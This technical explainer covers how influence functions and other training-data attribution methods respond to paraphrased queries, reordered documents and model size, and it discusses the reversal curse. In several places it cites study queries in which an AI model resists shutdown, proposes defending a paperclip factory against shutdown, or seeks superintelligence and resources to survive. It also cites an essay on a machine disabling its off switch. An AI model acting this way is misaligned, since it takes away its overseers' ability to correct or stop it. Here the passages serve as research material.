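A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first input is large for all text, and the second is positive for text about early American presidents and negative for other text. Let $A$ and $S$ be diagonal, with entries 9 and 1 for $A$ and 4 and 1 for $S$. Document A continues with the same word as the query, but the text before that word is unrelated. Document B is about the query's subject but continues with a different, related word. Each text has one position.

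| | Activation | Error | Gradient dot product | After K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | | |
| Document A | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | 8 × 5 = 40 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Document B | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 10 × 3 = 30 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

Without the correction, document A scores higher because its activation has the same large first entry as the query's and its error is identical. K-FAC divides the product of the first entries by 9, so the activation similarity becomes $9/9 - 1/1 = 0$, and document B then scores higher.

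The curvature correction is necessary for a good estimate, but it does not make the score insensitive to words. In this example it favors meaning only because the second input stands for a subject. If that input responded to one rare surname instead, the same arithmetic would move document B ahead because it contains the name. Like TF-IDF, the correction gives more weight to whatever is rare. Grosse and colleagues found that the top documents clearly shared tokens with the query when ranked with the correction (EK-FAC), but had no noticeable relationship to the query when ranked by the plain dot product.

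EK-FAC should also give less weight than K-FAC to documents that match only on topic. K-FAC estimates its two matrices as though the tokens in a text were independent. Grosse and colleagues expect this to be roughly right for directions that represent grammatical roles and wrong for those that represent the topic of a whole passage, where many tokens' gradients point the same way. The mean square of the sum of $T$ tokens' gradients grows in proportion to $T$ if they are independent, but to $T^2$ if they all point the same way. EK-FAC measures the summed gradients themselves, so it should find higher curvature along topic directions, which lowers their weight in the score.

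### Which part of the score each edit changes

A query's log-probability includes only the completion's tokens, but errors also reach positions in the prompt. Attention lets each position in a transformer draw on earlier ones, so the prediction of "George" depends on the positions of "first" and "President". Backpropagation follows the same links in reverse, so those positions have their own errors and activations, which contribute to the gradient. The multilayer perceptron in the last layer is an exception because no attention comes after it, so it receives errors only at the positions that predict a token of the completion.

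Rewording the prompt while keeping "George Washington" as the completion does not change the target tokens, so the errors at the top of the network differ only because the model's probabilities differ. The activations change more, especially in the lowest layers, where they mostly reflect individual tokens. The Thanksgiving article can keep its score if activations in higher layers remain similar for the two wordings, but the unchanged targets also help preserve the score. The Constitutional Convention control has the same targets, so any difference in influence between it and the reworded prompt comes mostly from how the model processes the context.

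Translation changes the tokens in both places. An English document and a Korean completion share almost no target tokens, so the highest layers should contribute little. The document can then keep its influence only through layers where the two contexts produce similar activations and the two predictions produce similar errors. Grosse and colleagues found that this cross-language influence grew with model size. Turkish is a weaker test than Korean for this query because it spells "George Washington" the same way English does.

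Swapping an entity changes the target only if the entity appears in the completion. In the word problem about clips, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends and then half as many again. If the completion were just "72", changing her name in the prompt would leave the target unchanged. But the completion that Grosse and colleagues scored works through the steps and repeats "Natalia", "clips" and "48", so a swap would also change many of its targets.

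Editing the document can affect both parts at once, since each of its tokens is a target for the position before it and an input for the positions after it. Grosse and colleagues use this double role to explain word-order effects. It also makes the score hard to interpret when it is broken down by position. The activation at a position depends on all earlier tokens and the error on all later ones, so a comma at which the model gathers information about a sentence could show a large influence even though erasing the comma would change little.

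They therefore also estimated the effect of erasing each token, once as an input and once as a target. For the query "Water is composed of", with the completion "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential document for the 52-billion-parameter model was a passage about fuel cells that includes the same sentence. "Water" had the most influence as an input, and "hydrogen" had the most as a target. In this passage, at least, the words that matter as context are easy to tell apart from those that matter as predictions, and both match the query exactly.

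### Shared phrases in small models, shared themes in large ones

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues ran queries on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters and read the training documents with the highest influence scores. For the query about refusing to be shut down, these documents shifted from texts that share the phrase "continue existing" to stories about survival as the models got larger. The same shift from shared wording to shared meaning appeared for other queries.

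In one example, a user suggests that an AI assistant could trade a little harmlessness for more helpfulness and later do the reverse. The assistant replies that this "encourages a race to the bottom". The smallest model's top document uses that phrase in a comment about parody and misinformation. The largest model's top document is about designing objectives for AI agents, with a cleaning robot as the example. For the word problem about clips, the document shown for the smallest model is a legal text on whether the clips securing an elevator car count as safety devices. The largest model's top document solves a trigonometry problem, and its second explains a paradox about friendship by adding up how many friends four girls have.

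In another query, the assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and has made Nickelback the official government band. All of the smallest model's top 50 documents contain keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback". The largest model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

For simple facts, the kind of document that ranks highest changes much less with model size. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the top documents state the answer even in the smallest model. Grosse and colleagues report that this is common for factual queries at every model size. For famous quotations, the top 100 documents all contain nearly identical passages in every model they examined. The growth in abstraction is therefore clearest for long, open-ended completions, but short factual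 ones are the easiest to use in an invariance test.

None of these comparisons tests invariance. Apart from the translations, they come from people reading the top documents for unaltered queries, and a document that shares a theme with a query usually shares words with it too. For example, the passage about the friendship paradox repeats the word "friend", and the word problem has Natalia selling clips to "48 of her friends". The assistant's reply about the proposed trade recommends "explicit constraints on harm and reward", and the document about the cleaning robot discusses reducing harm with an "explicit reward signal". These documents are clearly closer to their queries than the elevator case is, but it is unknown how much of their score would remain if the wording changed.

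When asked for a plan to make many paperclips, the assistant proposed defending its factory against attempts to shut it down. For the largest model, the documents with the highest influence scores were mostly articles about the dangers of advanced AI, and many of them discuss a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk on this research, Grosse says that asking the same question about staplers does not produce this sort of answer. The documents match the answer's theme, but the theme seems to appear only when the prompt mentions paperclips.

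The lists also leave out the documents that Grosse and colleagues marked as spurious, which probably include some of the purest word matches. Their criterion was

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert_2}{\lVert v\rVert_1} > \frac{2}{3}$$

where $v$ lists the influence of each token. If $k$ tokens share the influence equally and the rest have none, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the rule excludes documents in which one or two tokens account for nearly everything. This could make any model's list look more thematic. It is unlikely to explain the difference between small and large models, though, since many word matches remained in the small model's lists.

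Part of the change probably comes from activations. A larger model may have similar activations for two texts on the same theme even when they share few words. Errors may also contribute. A large model is more likely to be nearly certain that "bottom" follows "a race to the", and the error for a nearly certain prediction is close to zero. Documents that share only a familiar phrase with the query would then lose influence even if the large model's representations were no more abstract. The top scores fall with model size. The highest-scoring document for the proposed trade has a score of 0.681 in the smallest model, enough to roughly double the completion's probability, and 0.126 in the largest, enough to raise it by about 13%. This drop fits the explanation based on errors, but it would also fit if influence were spread over more documents in the larger model.

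Later work gives some reasons to doubt that gradients become less tied to form as models grow. Kim and colleagues varied questions and answer formats separately and found that gradient similarity depended mainly on format at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and at checkpoints throughout pretraining. They left out the gradients of the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors, so that shared answer tokens could not raise the similarity directly. The errors that reach the rest of the network still depend on the answer token, so this removes only part of the tokens' effect. But shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because gradients were also similar between questions with options labeled A to D and questions with options labeled W to Z.

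The conflict with the 2023 results is smaller than it appears. Kim and colleagues studied fine-tuning examples, and their largest model is a quarter the size of the 52-billion-parameter model. Their measure also averages over all pairs of examples from two datasets. With 64 questions in each dataset, there are 4,096 pairs, and at most 64 compare a question with itself in another format, so even a strong match between two versions of the same question would hardly change the average. The experiment is good evidence that gradients for different questions of the same type have little in common once the format changes, but it provides little evidence about whether a gradient can identify one particular fact.

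Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between gradient methods and word overlap in fine-tuned models, and this was consistent across model sizes. If gradient rankings moved steadily away from shared words as models grew, that agreement should fall.

Larger models also seem to retain information about the individual words in their input. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained simple classifiers to recover a word's dictionary form from a model's activations at each layer. Accuracy declined with depth in small standard text-generating models but stayed higher in the deeper layers of large ones. A large model's activations can therefore represent a theme and still contain the information needed to match texts by individual words.

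### Influence from one group of layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers as independent, so an influence score is a sum with one term per layer:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{I}_{\ell}(z_m)$$

A researcher can add up the terms for only some of the layers. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest when averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 documents for each. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for queries involving memorized quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for those involving arithmetic, code and translation. The 810-million-parameter model showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

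They then took the 10,000 most influential documents for a query and reranked them using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. In one query, the assistant says it wants to become superintelligent and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". The top document for the upper third is a management text about organizations that "survive and thrive in a rapidly changing environment". The top document for the lower third is about fake "superintelligent video". For the middle third, it is an essay arguing that a machine with a goal would have reason to disable its own off switch.

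For the inflation query, the top documents for the upper and lower thirds both discuss the Consumer Price Index by name. The top document for the middle third lists economic indicators, such as consumer confidence, house prices and personal spending.

The two similarities may explain this. Errors in the upper layers are close to the exact token the model has to predict, so they favor documents with the same targets. Activations in the lower layers are close to the exact tokens the model has read. In a completion of several words, those tokens include most of the answer, since the model reads "Consumer Price" before it predicts "Index". The middle layers are furthest from both the tokens the model has read and the token it has to predict.

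In the inflation example, the middle third's top document is on the right topic but does not give the answer, "Consumer Price Index". Influence for this query was concentrated in the upper layers, so a score restricted to the middle layers leaves most of it out. Such a score might change little when someone rewords the query, because it depends less on exact tokens, but it might change just as little when someone changes the fact and keeps the topic.

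The evidence for these patterns is thin. Grosse and colleagues show one top document for each third of the layers, for only two queries, and chose them all from documents that already ranked highly when every layer counted. They also scored only the multilayer perceptrons. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) compared layers in models of several types and sizes and concluded that middle attention layers give better influence estimates than the first layers, which work from 2022 had favored. This supports using middle layers, including the attention layers that Grosse and colleagues left out, but better influence estimates may still depend on wording.

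Research on activations weakens the case that meaning replaces words in the middle layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) tested each layer with groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but differs in meaning. A layer passed if its activations for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor's.

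Word overlap caused failures at every depth, but fewer in the later layers. Token identity was hardest to recover around the middle of the network, but most measures of meaning were also lower there, and the best representations usually came later. Even models trained to compare meanings had trouble when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a color, or only the relation between two things.

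These tests cover only the activation half of the influence score and don't measure errors directly. They do suggest another explanation for the 2023 result. Middle-layer influence may look thematic partly because the words are harder to recover there, and not because the layer represents the specific fact well. If so, a list of economic indicators is the kind of document that would rank highest.

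Rizwan and colleagues also edited facts directly in models' weights, which is closer to what an influence score estimates. The edits also affected prompts that shared words with the edited one but were about something else. This would be expected if those prompts produced similar activations in the edited layer, because changing a weight matrix for one input affects every input that resembles it. Training on a document that states one fact could likewise raise the probability of an answer to a different question that shares only words with the document.

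## Rewording the query: how different attribution methods respond

Attribution methods compare a query with a document in different ways, so the same overlap after rewording can be good evidence about one method and almost none about another.

### One fact in three wordings

The query "The first President of the United States was", with the completion "George Washington", can be paraphrased closely or distantly. A close paraphrase, "The United States had as its first President", keeps all the prompt's content words. A distant paraphrase, "The American presidency was held before anyone else by", keeps none. The table shows how many content words each of three sentences shares with each version of the query, including its completion.

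| Sentence in the pool | Original | Close paraphrase | Distant paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "George Washington was the first President of the United States." | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| "No one held the highest American office before George Washington." | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "The first Vice President of the United States was John Adams." | 4 | 4 | 0 |

For the original query, a plain word count ranks the John Adams sentence above the sentence that states the right fact in other words. The close paraphrase leaves every count unchanged, so it doesn't expose this error. The distant paraphrase changes the ranking. BM25 gives "Washington" more weight than "first" because it is rarer. Since the name stays in the completion, BM25 might rank both Washington sentences above the John Adams one for every wording, even though it has no access to meaning.

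An embedding method should turn all three queries into nearly the same vector and so return nearly the same ranking. The John Adams sentence is the difficult case for this method because it differs from a correct sentence by only a few words.

The result for hidden-state similarity depends on which states the method compares. An average over all positions includes the states at "first" and "President", words that the distant paraphrase removes. The last token is "Washington" in all three queries, but its state probably reflects the model's prediction of the next token more than the fact itself.

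Gradient methods should keep most of their scores after the close paraphrase. After the distant paraphrase, the unchanged answer still raises the score of every document that contains "George Washington", but documents that match only on the phrase "first President" should lose influence.

### Invariance that comes from an encoder

Developers train text-embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. If an embedding method returns the same ten documents for both paraphrases, this mainly confirms that the embedding model's training worked. The language model whose answer needs explaining affects the ranking only through the completion, if it wrote it. The ranking would be the same for a language model that had never trained on any of the ten documents, as long as it gave the same answer.

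An encoder can also supply the invariance in a less obvious way, as in the attribution system of Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Guide Labs ran the training corpus through a separate encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and stored a vector for each of about 11 billion chunks of text. To explain an output, the system runs each chunk of the output through Steerling-8B and averages the hidden states. A small network converts this average into a vector in the encoder's space, and the system returns the training chunks with the closest stored vectors.

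The query vector starts from Steerling's own hidden states, as in a hidden-state method, but Guide Labs trained the small network to map those states into the encoder's space. The better the network does this, the more it removes differences that the encoder would ignore, including differences in how Steerling processes two wordings of the same statement. The stored vectors come from the encoder alone, so a text that Steerling had never trained on would, if added to the index, score as highly as an identical text from the training data.

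The ranking may be invariant for an even simpler reason. The description suggests that the system processes the output without the prompt. If so, rewording the prompt cannot change the ranking as long as the output stays the same.

Guide Labs call the system a proxy for influence, not a causal account. They chose similarity search because inverting the Hessian was intractable at their scale. The distinction between proxy and cause matters for checking whether a model generalizes from proprietary fine-tuning data or falls back on pretraining, which is one use they list for training-data attribution. If both datasets contain texts that make the same point, similarity search will score those texts about equally, whichever one the model learned from.

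Guide Labs also tested the search index by using 1,000 chunks from the index as queries. The correct chunk appeared in the top ten 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the vectors did little to impair retrieval, but the test bypassed the network that converts Steerling's states and did not measure influence.

One could test what Steerling contributes by running the encoder directly on the output text and comparing the two rankings. The result could depend on Steerling's internal processing only where the rankings differ, and even those differences might be errors in the conversion.

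### Paraphrases against distractors

Hidden-state methods that do without a separate encoder depend on how the language model itself represents the two wordings. Rizwan and colleagues' triplet test bears on this directly. For an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $x$, the success rate at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(a,p,x)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,x),\, d_\ell(p,x)\}\big]$$

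where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of triplets and $d_\ell$ is the distance between two texts' hidden states after scaling them to the same length. If the three distances came in random order, the success rate would be one third.

One triplet consists of "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". A layer that places the distractor closer to the original than the paraphrase is gives the shared phrase more weight than the person. Rizwan and colleagues ran 125,000 such comparisons on 5,000 facts, and also used 4,752 sets of image captions.

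When the researchers averaged the states of pretrained Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models over all tokens, the success rate often dipped around the middle of the network before recovering. On the factual prompts, using the last token's state consistently worked worse than using the averaged state. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second.

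Dedicated embedding models were nearly perfect on the factual prompts. They had trouble with attributes and relations in the captions, for example when the distractor put a motorcycle outside a building instead of inside it. This suggests that an embedding method would handle replacing one person with another well, but might struggle to tell the first President from the first Vice President.

The last-token result is a problem for hidden-state attribution because one of the methods in Schoenegger and Roth's comparison uses the last token's final-layer hidden state. In the Fleming example, the model has to predict a place after the last token of both the original and the distractor, which may be why their states are so similar.

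If a layer fails the triplet test, rankings based on that layer may give a query more top documents in common with its distractor than with its paraphrase. A test that included only the paraphrase could miss this, because the query and paraphrase might still share many top documents. However, the triplets compare short prompts with each other, while attribution compares a query with documents that can be hundreds of words long. Averaging over a long document dilutes the one sentence that states a fact, so hidden-state attribution may be even less specific than the triplet results suggest.

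Rizwan and colleagues found a similar weakness with longer texts. For each of 500 articles, they had a language model write a decoy that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore, which compares hidden states, rated the decoy at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to the text, did so in 20%. The two scores use different models, so hidden states may not explain the whole gap.

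In the weight-editing experiment, 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B changed the most likely next token for 56.6% of unrelated prompts that shared wording with an edited prompt, and for 49.3% of those that did not. The rate was only 7.3 percentage points higher with shared wording, so most of the disruption did not depend on it.

### Stating the fact and changing the prediction

In 2024, Chang and colleagues compared word overlap, embeddings and gradients on the full pretraining corpus of a large model. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters for two passes over the English part of C4, a collection of web text. Besides the Wikipedia sentence search described earlier, they searched all 365 million C4 passages for the 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the results for the same 5,415 facts.

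| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability after one training step on a top-ten passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The pattern is the same as in the Wikipedia search, but here TrackStar's passages changed the prediction 2.5 times as much as BM25's. A separate model judged whether each passage stated the fact, and about one in eight of its judgments was wrong in a manual check. Those errors affect every method, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

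The experiment did not test paraphrases, because each of the 97 types of fact had a single handwritten template, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". But its results suggest how each method would respond to one. BM25 probably did well because the query contains two names, "Carleton College" and "USA", and a passage with both is likely to be relevant. Rewording the rest of the prompt would not change the names, so BM25's top ten passages might hardly change. Keeping the names would help TrackStar too, because 62% of its top passages contained at least part of the answer. With facts like these, getting mostly the same passages after rewording would be weak evidence that either method retrieves passages by meaning.

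The gradients also reflected the templates' wording. With a standard curvature correction, the top results included passages that mostly just resembled the template. TrackStar reduces this effect by estimating part of its curvature matrix from the queries, which lowers the weight of gradient directions that many queries share. On the Wikipedia sentences, this raised the share of facts with a correct sentence in the top ten from 41% to 50%.

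A paraphrase test would be fairer if the researcher estimated the matrix for this correction from both the original and the reworded queries. If the estimate uses only the original templates, the correction will not remove directions specific to the new wording, and the rankings could change even if the method handles the fact itself in the same way.

Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier evaluations on pretraining data, including Chang and colleagues', did not verify that high-scoring examples had the property relevant to the model's behavior. The examples might only share another feature that occurs alongside that property. The objection is too strong for Chang and colleagues' facts, since they checked which passages stated them. But a template's wording is a good example of a feature that can occur alongside the relevant property.

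The plain gradient dot product favors long passages, which tend to have large gradients even when they are irrelevant. Because these passages are generic, the results before and after a paraphrase could overlap almost perfectly. Gradient cosine removes much of this bias by correcting for the size of each gradient.

The size of the candidate pool also affects the scores. Chang and colleagues first tested TRAK with only 300 distractors per query, as earlier work had done. They averaged the reciprocal rank of the first correct sentence for each fact, so a score of 1 would mean that a correct sentence always came first. TRAK scored 0.401 in this test, but only 0.001 when the pool contained all 19.6 million sentences. A paraphrase test with a few hundred candidates could be similarly misleading, because a small pool contains few documents that could displace the original ones.

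Their one-step training measure could be a useful addition to a paraphrase test. The tester would train the model for one step on the original query's top passages, then measure how much the answer's probability rises under the reworded prompt. If it rises about as much as under the original prompt, the passages support the answer in both wordings, even if the attribution method ranks them differently. The passages could also produce this result just by containing the answer's name, so the test would need a control like the Constitutional Convention prompt.

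### Agreement between families

Schoenegger and Roth's comparison of twelve methods is broader but uses much smaller pools. The seven base models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the five tasks were general instructions, math, code, reading comprehension and a fact-tracing benchmark. Four of the methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states or attention patterns, two used text embeddings, and three used word overlap.

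Rankings from gradients and from text embeddings had almost no correlation with each other. For the pairwise predictions that showed low agreement between families, Schoenegger and Roth fitted a predictor with a single weight to each test item. The predictor can only follow the other method's order or reverse it, so its accuracy is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two methods for that item. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 in either direction, and 65% to one of 0.3. Apart from pairings of word overlap with text embeddings, then, methods from different families had a typical correlation of at most about 0.3, even without counting the sign.

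This relationship also helps explain a surprising result within the gradient family. Simple gradient similarity predicted the pairwise choices of a Hessian-corrected method well, even though the average rank correlation between the two methods was negligible. This can happen if their rankings agree on some test items and are reversed on others, so that the correlations cancel out. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that low average correlation need not rule out using one method in place of another. But a user would need to know when to reverse the ranking, so high pairwise accuracy alone does not show that two methods would select the same supporting documents.

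Agreement within the family also varied by task. On general instructions, one gradient method predicted the Hessian-corrected method's choices with only 56% accuracy, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other tasks.

To see what drove the differences, Schoenegger and Roth read the five nearest examples that pairs of methods returned in 60 cases. BM25 often matched repeated instructions and persona descriptions. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings more often grouped examples by type of response, sometimes placing safety refusals next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. Rewording the standard instructions should therefore change BM25's results most. The other methods' results might be stable because the type of response stays the same, and they could be just as stable if the question asked for a different fact.

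However, their word-overlap scores are less direct than ordinary BM25 scores. Two documents count as similar if they share words with the same other documents, even if they share few words with each other. This may partly explain why word overlap agreed best with text embeddings, and plain BM25 might agree less with those embeddings.

### Overlap under paraphrase in pretrained models

A limited search found no study that measures how many of its top-ranked documents an attribution method keeps when someone rewords a query to a pretrained model. The closest result is the 99.3% retrieval rate reported by Hinterleitner and colleagues, but it comes from fine-tuning examples and only five candidates.

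*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports how stable influence scores were across different sets of evaluation prompts. For two sets of harmful prompts with different class balances, the scores of 200 training examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.862. The two top-50 lists shared 40 examples (a Jaccard similarity of 0.667), compared with 12.5 expected by chance. The correlation was still 0.63 to 0.72 when one of the sets also included harmless prompts. Much of the stability therefore does not depend on the prompts being of the same kind. Neither comparison tests reworded versions of the same question.

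Anyone with access to TrackStar's index could make the missing measurement with fairly little compute. Chang and colleagues computed a compressed gradient for each C4 passage once and stored the results, which take up 87 terabytes. Testing two paraphrases of each of the 5,415 facts would require 10,830 new query gradients but no new passage gradients.

Moderately common facts are probably best for such a test. Among facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. The share was lower for facts with more than 10,000 such passages. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns these very common facts early in training, which leaves only small gradients at the final checkpoint. George Washington's presidency is probably one of them, so it would make a poor test item.

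## Rewording or reordering the training document

An invariance test can also keep the query fixed and change the document. The edited document can put the answer before or after the rest of the fact. Rewording a prompt can't change this order, because the completion always follows the prompt.

Grosse and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023 with short training sequences they wrote themselves, none of which were in the corpus.

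### Two invented facts

The idea came from the top documents for the George Washington query, which consistently contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" followed by the name. For the larger models, the phrase varied a good deal, but the order stayed the same. *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* mentions that sentences in this order may be more common in the corpus, which could explain the pattern regardless of how the model learns.

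Scoring handwritten sequences one at a time rules out that explanation. Grosse and colleagues also invented the facts, so that the model would have to learn a new association. One query pairs the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff", and the other pairs "Gleem is composed of" with "hydrogenium and oxium". They got similar results with real facts.

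They scored six groups of sequences for each query. The reversed sentence in the table is theirs, and the other examples only illustrate the kind of edit.

| Change to the training sequence | Example | Influence on the Astrobia query |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, with the name still last | "Astrobia, a republic, had as its first President Zorald Pfaff." | High, like that of an exact copy of the query |
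| Name removed | "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was a farmer." | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | "The first Vice President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." | Reduced |
| Irrelevant text | "Bread rises because yeast gives off gas." | Near zero |
| Order reversed | "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia." | Much reduced, but above zero |
| Order reversed, relation removed | "Zorald Pfaff" | Same as with the relation |

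The gleem query gave the same pattern. Rewordings kept their influence as long as "hydrogenium and oxium" came after "gleem", and reversing the order reduced it.

Rewording hardly changed the scores for any of the three model sizes that Grosse shows in his talk. On its own, this is weak evidence that influence depends on meaning, because the reworded sequences keep the invented names, and BM25 would probably score them highly too.

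A sequence without the name has almost no influence even if it repeats the whole prompt, so a matching context is not enough for high influence. The name is not enough either, because changing the meaning lowers the influence even when the name stays in place. Irrelevant text scores near zero, so the high scores don't come from sequences that would support any answer.

The reversed sentence is the most informative case because it contains exactly the same words as the query and states the same fact, yet has much less influence than an exact copy. Neither shared words nor shared meaning can explain that difference. BM25 would give the reversed sentence and the exact copy the same score, and a text-embedding method would probably rate them as nearly identical.

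### Influence from the name alone

The reversed sentence keeps some influence, so the model might still be learning a little about the relation from it. To check, Grosse and colleagues removed the relation and left the name, and the influence did not change. They conclude that the remaining influence comes from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and that the model has not transferred any knowledge of who held the office. In the gleem example, removing the word "gleem" from the reversed sentence also made no difference.

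A name can raise the completion's probability by itself because the tokenizer probably splits an invented name into several pieces, and the query scores the model on all of them. The relation helps the model predict the first piece, but the later pieces depend mostly on the name's spelling, which the model can learn from any text containing "Zorald Pfaff". In the reversed sentence, the name comes before the mention of Astrobia's first President, so the model never has to predict the name after reading the relation. Influence depends on a match in both context and prediction, so a relation that follows the name adds nothing.

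The comparison covers two invented facts without repeated estimates, so it could miss a small contribution from the relation. It is still a better control than some alternatives. Sindlinger and colleagues compare a document's influence on a correct statement $s^+$ with its influence on an incorrect one $s^-$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-)$$

This subtraction removes influence that the two statements share. But if $s^-$ replaces Zorald Pfaff with another name, the reversed sentence would still get a positive result, because it contains Zorald Pfaff and not the replacement. Deleting the relation from the document shows that the name is responsible for that result.

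Using several templates for each query doesn't solve the problem. The factual benchmark in the same study expresses each relation in three ways, such as "X was born in Y", "X's place of birth is Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". All three end with Y, the answer, so they vary the wording but not the order.

### English before Mandarin

The order effect also appears in translation. One of Grosse and colleagues' queries is an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, with its Mandarin translation as the completion. The top 100 documents were mostly English statements followed by Mandarin translations. They report that putting the Mandarin first reduced influence by at least an order of magnitude, and that the remaining influence of some documents might have been noise. They found the same trend at different model sizes.

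The example printed in full, five English sentences about a performer's career, each with its Mandarin translation, shows a smaller drop. Its influence is 0.116 when the English comes first and 0.030 when the Mandarin comes first, about a fourfold drop. The Mandarin sentences alone score 0.020.

Two thirds of the reversed document's influence could therefore come from the Mandarin text rather than the translation pairs. Subtracting 0.020 from both scores leaves 0.096 for the original order and 0.010 for the reversed one, a nearly tenfold difference. This correction is rough, because a document's influence need not equal the sum of its parts' influences. It also doesn't reconcile the example with the reported figure, which concerns the uncorrected scores. The printed document may show a smaller effect than most.

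Part of the remaining 0.010 may come from the document's layout. In the reversed version, each English sentence except the last comes directly before the Mandarin half of the next pair, so the model still trains on switching from English to Mandarin, though not on translating the preceding sentence.

It is less clear here than in the Astrobia case that influence should survive reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, a 2026 paper, points out that swapping A and B is not always a valid inversion, and that a fair test needs the correct inverse relation. A document that puts the Mandarin first demonstrates translation into English, which is a different task. A person could learn vocabulary from it that helps in both directions, so one might hope for some transfer. But losing influence on a different task is a smaller failure than losing it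 on a restatement of the same fact.

### Context and prediction in different layers

Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a transformer builds increasingly abstract representations of the words it has read, from the bottom layers upwards, and forms its detailed prediction of the next token in the top layers. For the George Washington query, the lower layers therefore represent "The first President of the United States was" and the top layers represent "George Washington".

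Training on a document that gives "George Washington" first and his office second changes how the lower layers represent the name and how the top layers predict phrases about the presidency. The query has the reverse order, so it depends on how the lower layers represent the presidency and how the top layers predict the name. Since different layers have separate weights, an update to one doesn't directly update the other.

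The experiment with invented facts doesn't test this hypothesis directly. The hypothesis predicts that a model that reuses the same weights in every layer will be less sensitive to order.

Grosse and colleagues also stress that their result concerns influence functions, not the full training process. The scores are a local approximation around the final weights, so a model might learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear changes that the approximation misses. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) adds that influence functions don't account for when in training a model sees a document, although this can affect what it learns. Testing whether the order effect belongs to the model or only to the scores therefore requires actual training runs.

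### The reversal curse in fine-tuned models

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, carried out that training at about the same time. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on statements about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in 30 facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, to help the models learn that such statements can be reversed.

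They then tested each fact with ten wordings the models had not seen. When training and test both put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When both put the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the test reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.0% for facts learned with the name first and 0.1% for facts learned with the description first.

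The results agree with both halves of the influence experiment. The high score on new wordings shows that a model can carry a fact from one phrasing to another if the order stays the same. This evidence differs a little from Grosse and colleagues', because each fact had 30 paraphrases in training, while an influence score concerns a single document. The near-zero scores show that what the model learns does not carry over when the order is reversed.

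Scoring only exact answers could miss a small improvement, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. As with removing the relation in the Astrobia experiment, the model had practised both names, so any advantage for the correct one must come from the relation. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three at each of four model sizes. In 11 of the 12, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. The runs all used the same 30 facts, so this doesn't show that the training did harm, but it makes it unlikely that the statistical tests were too weak to detect a real benefit.

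Increasing the training data to 40,000 documents did not help, and a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters still had zero accuracy on reversed questions. Yet GPT-3 models of every size answered nearly all reversed questions correctly when the statement was in the prompt. They could infer the reversed fact from the prompt but had not learned it from training.

Berglund and colleagues explain this by suggesting that training a model to predict B after A may change its representation of A to include information about B. That training step doesn't reward changing the representation of B, because the model doesn't have to predict A from B.

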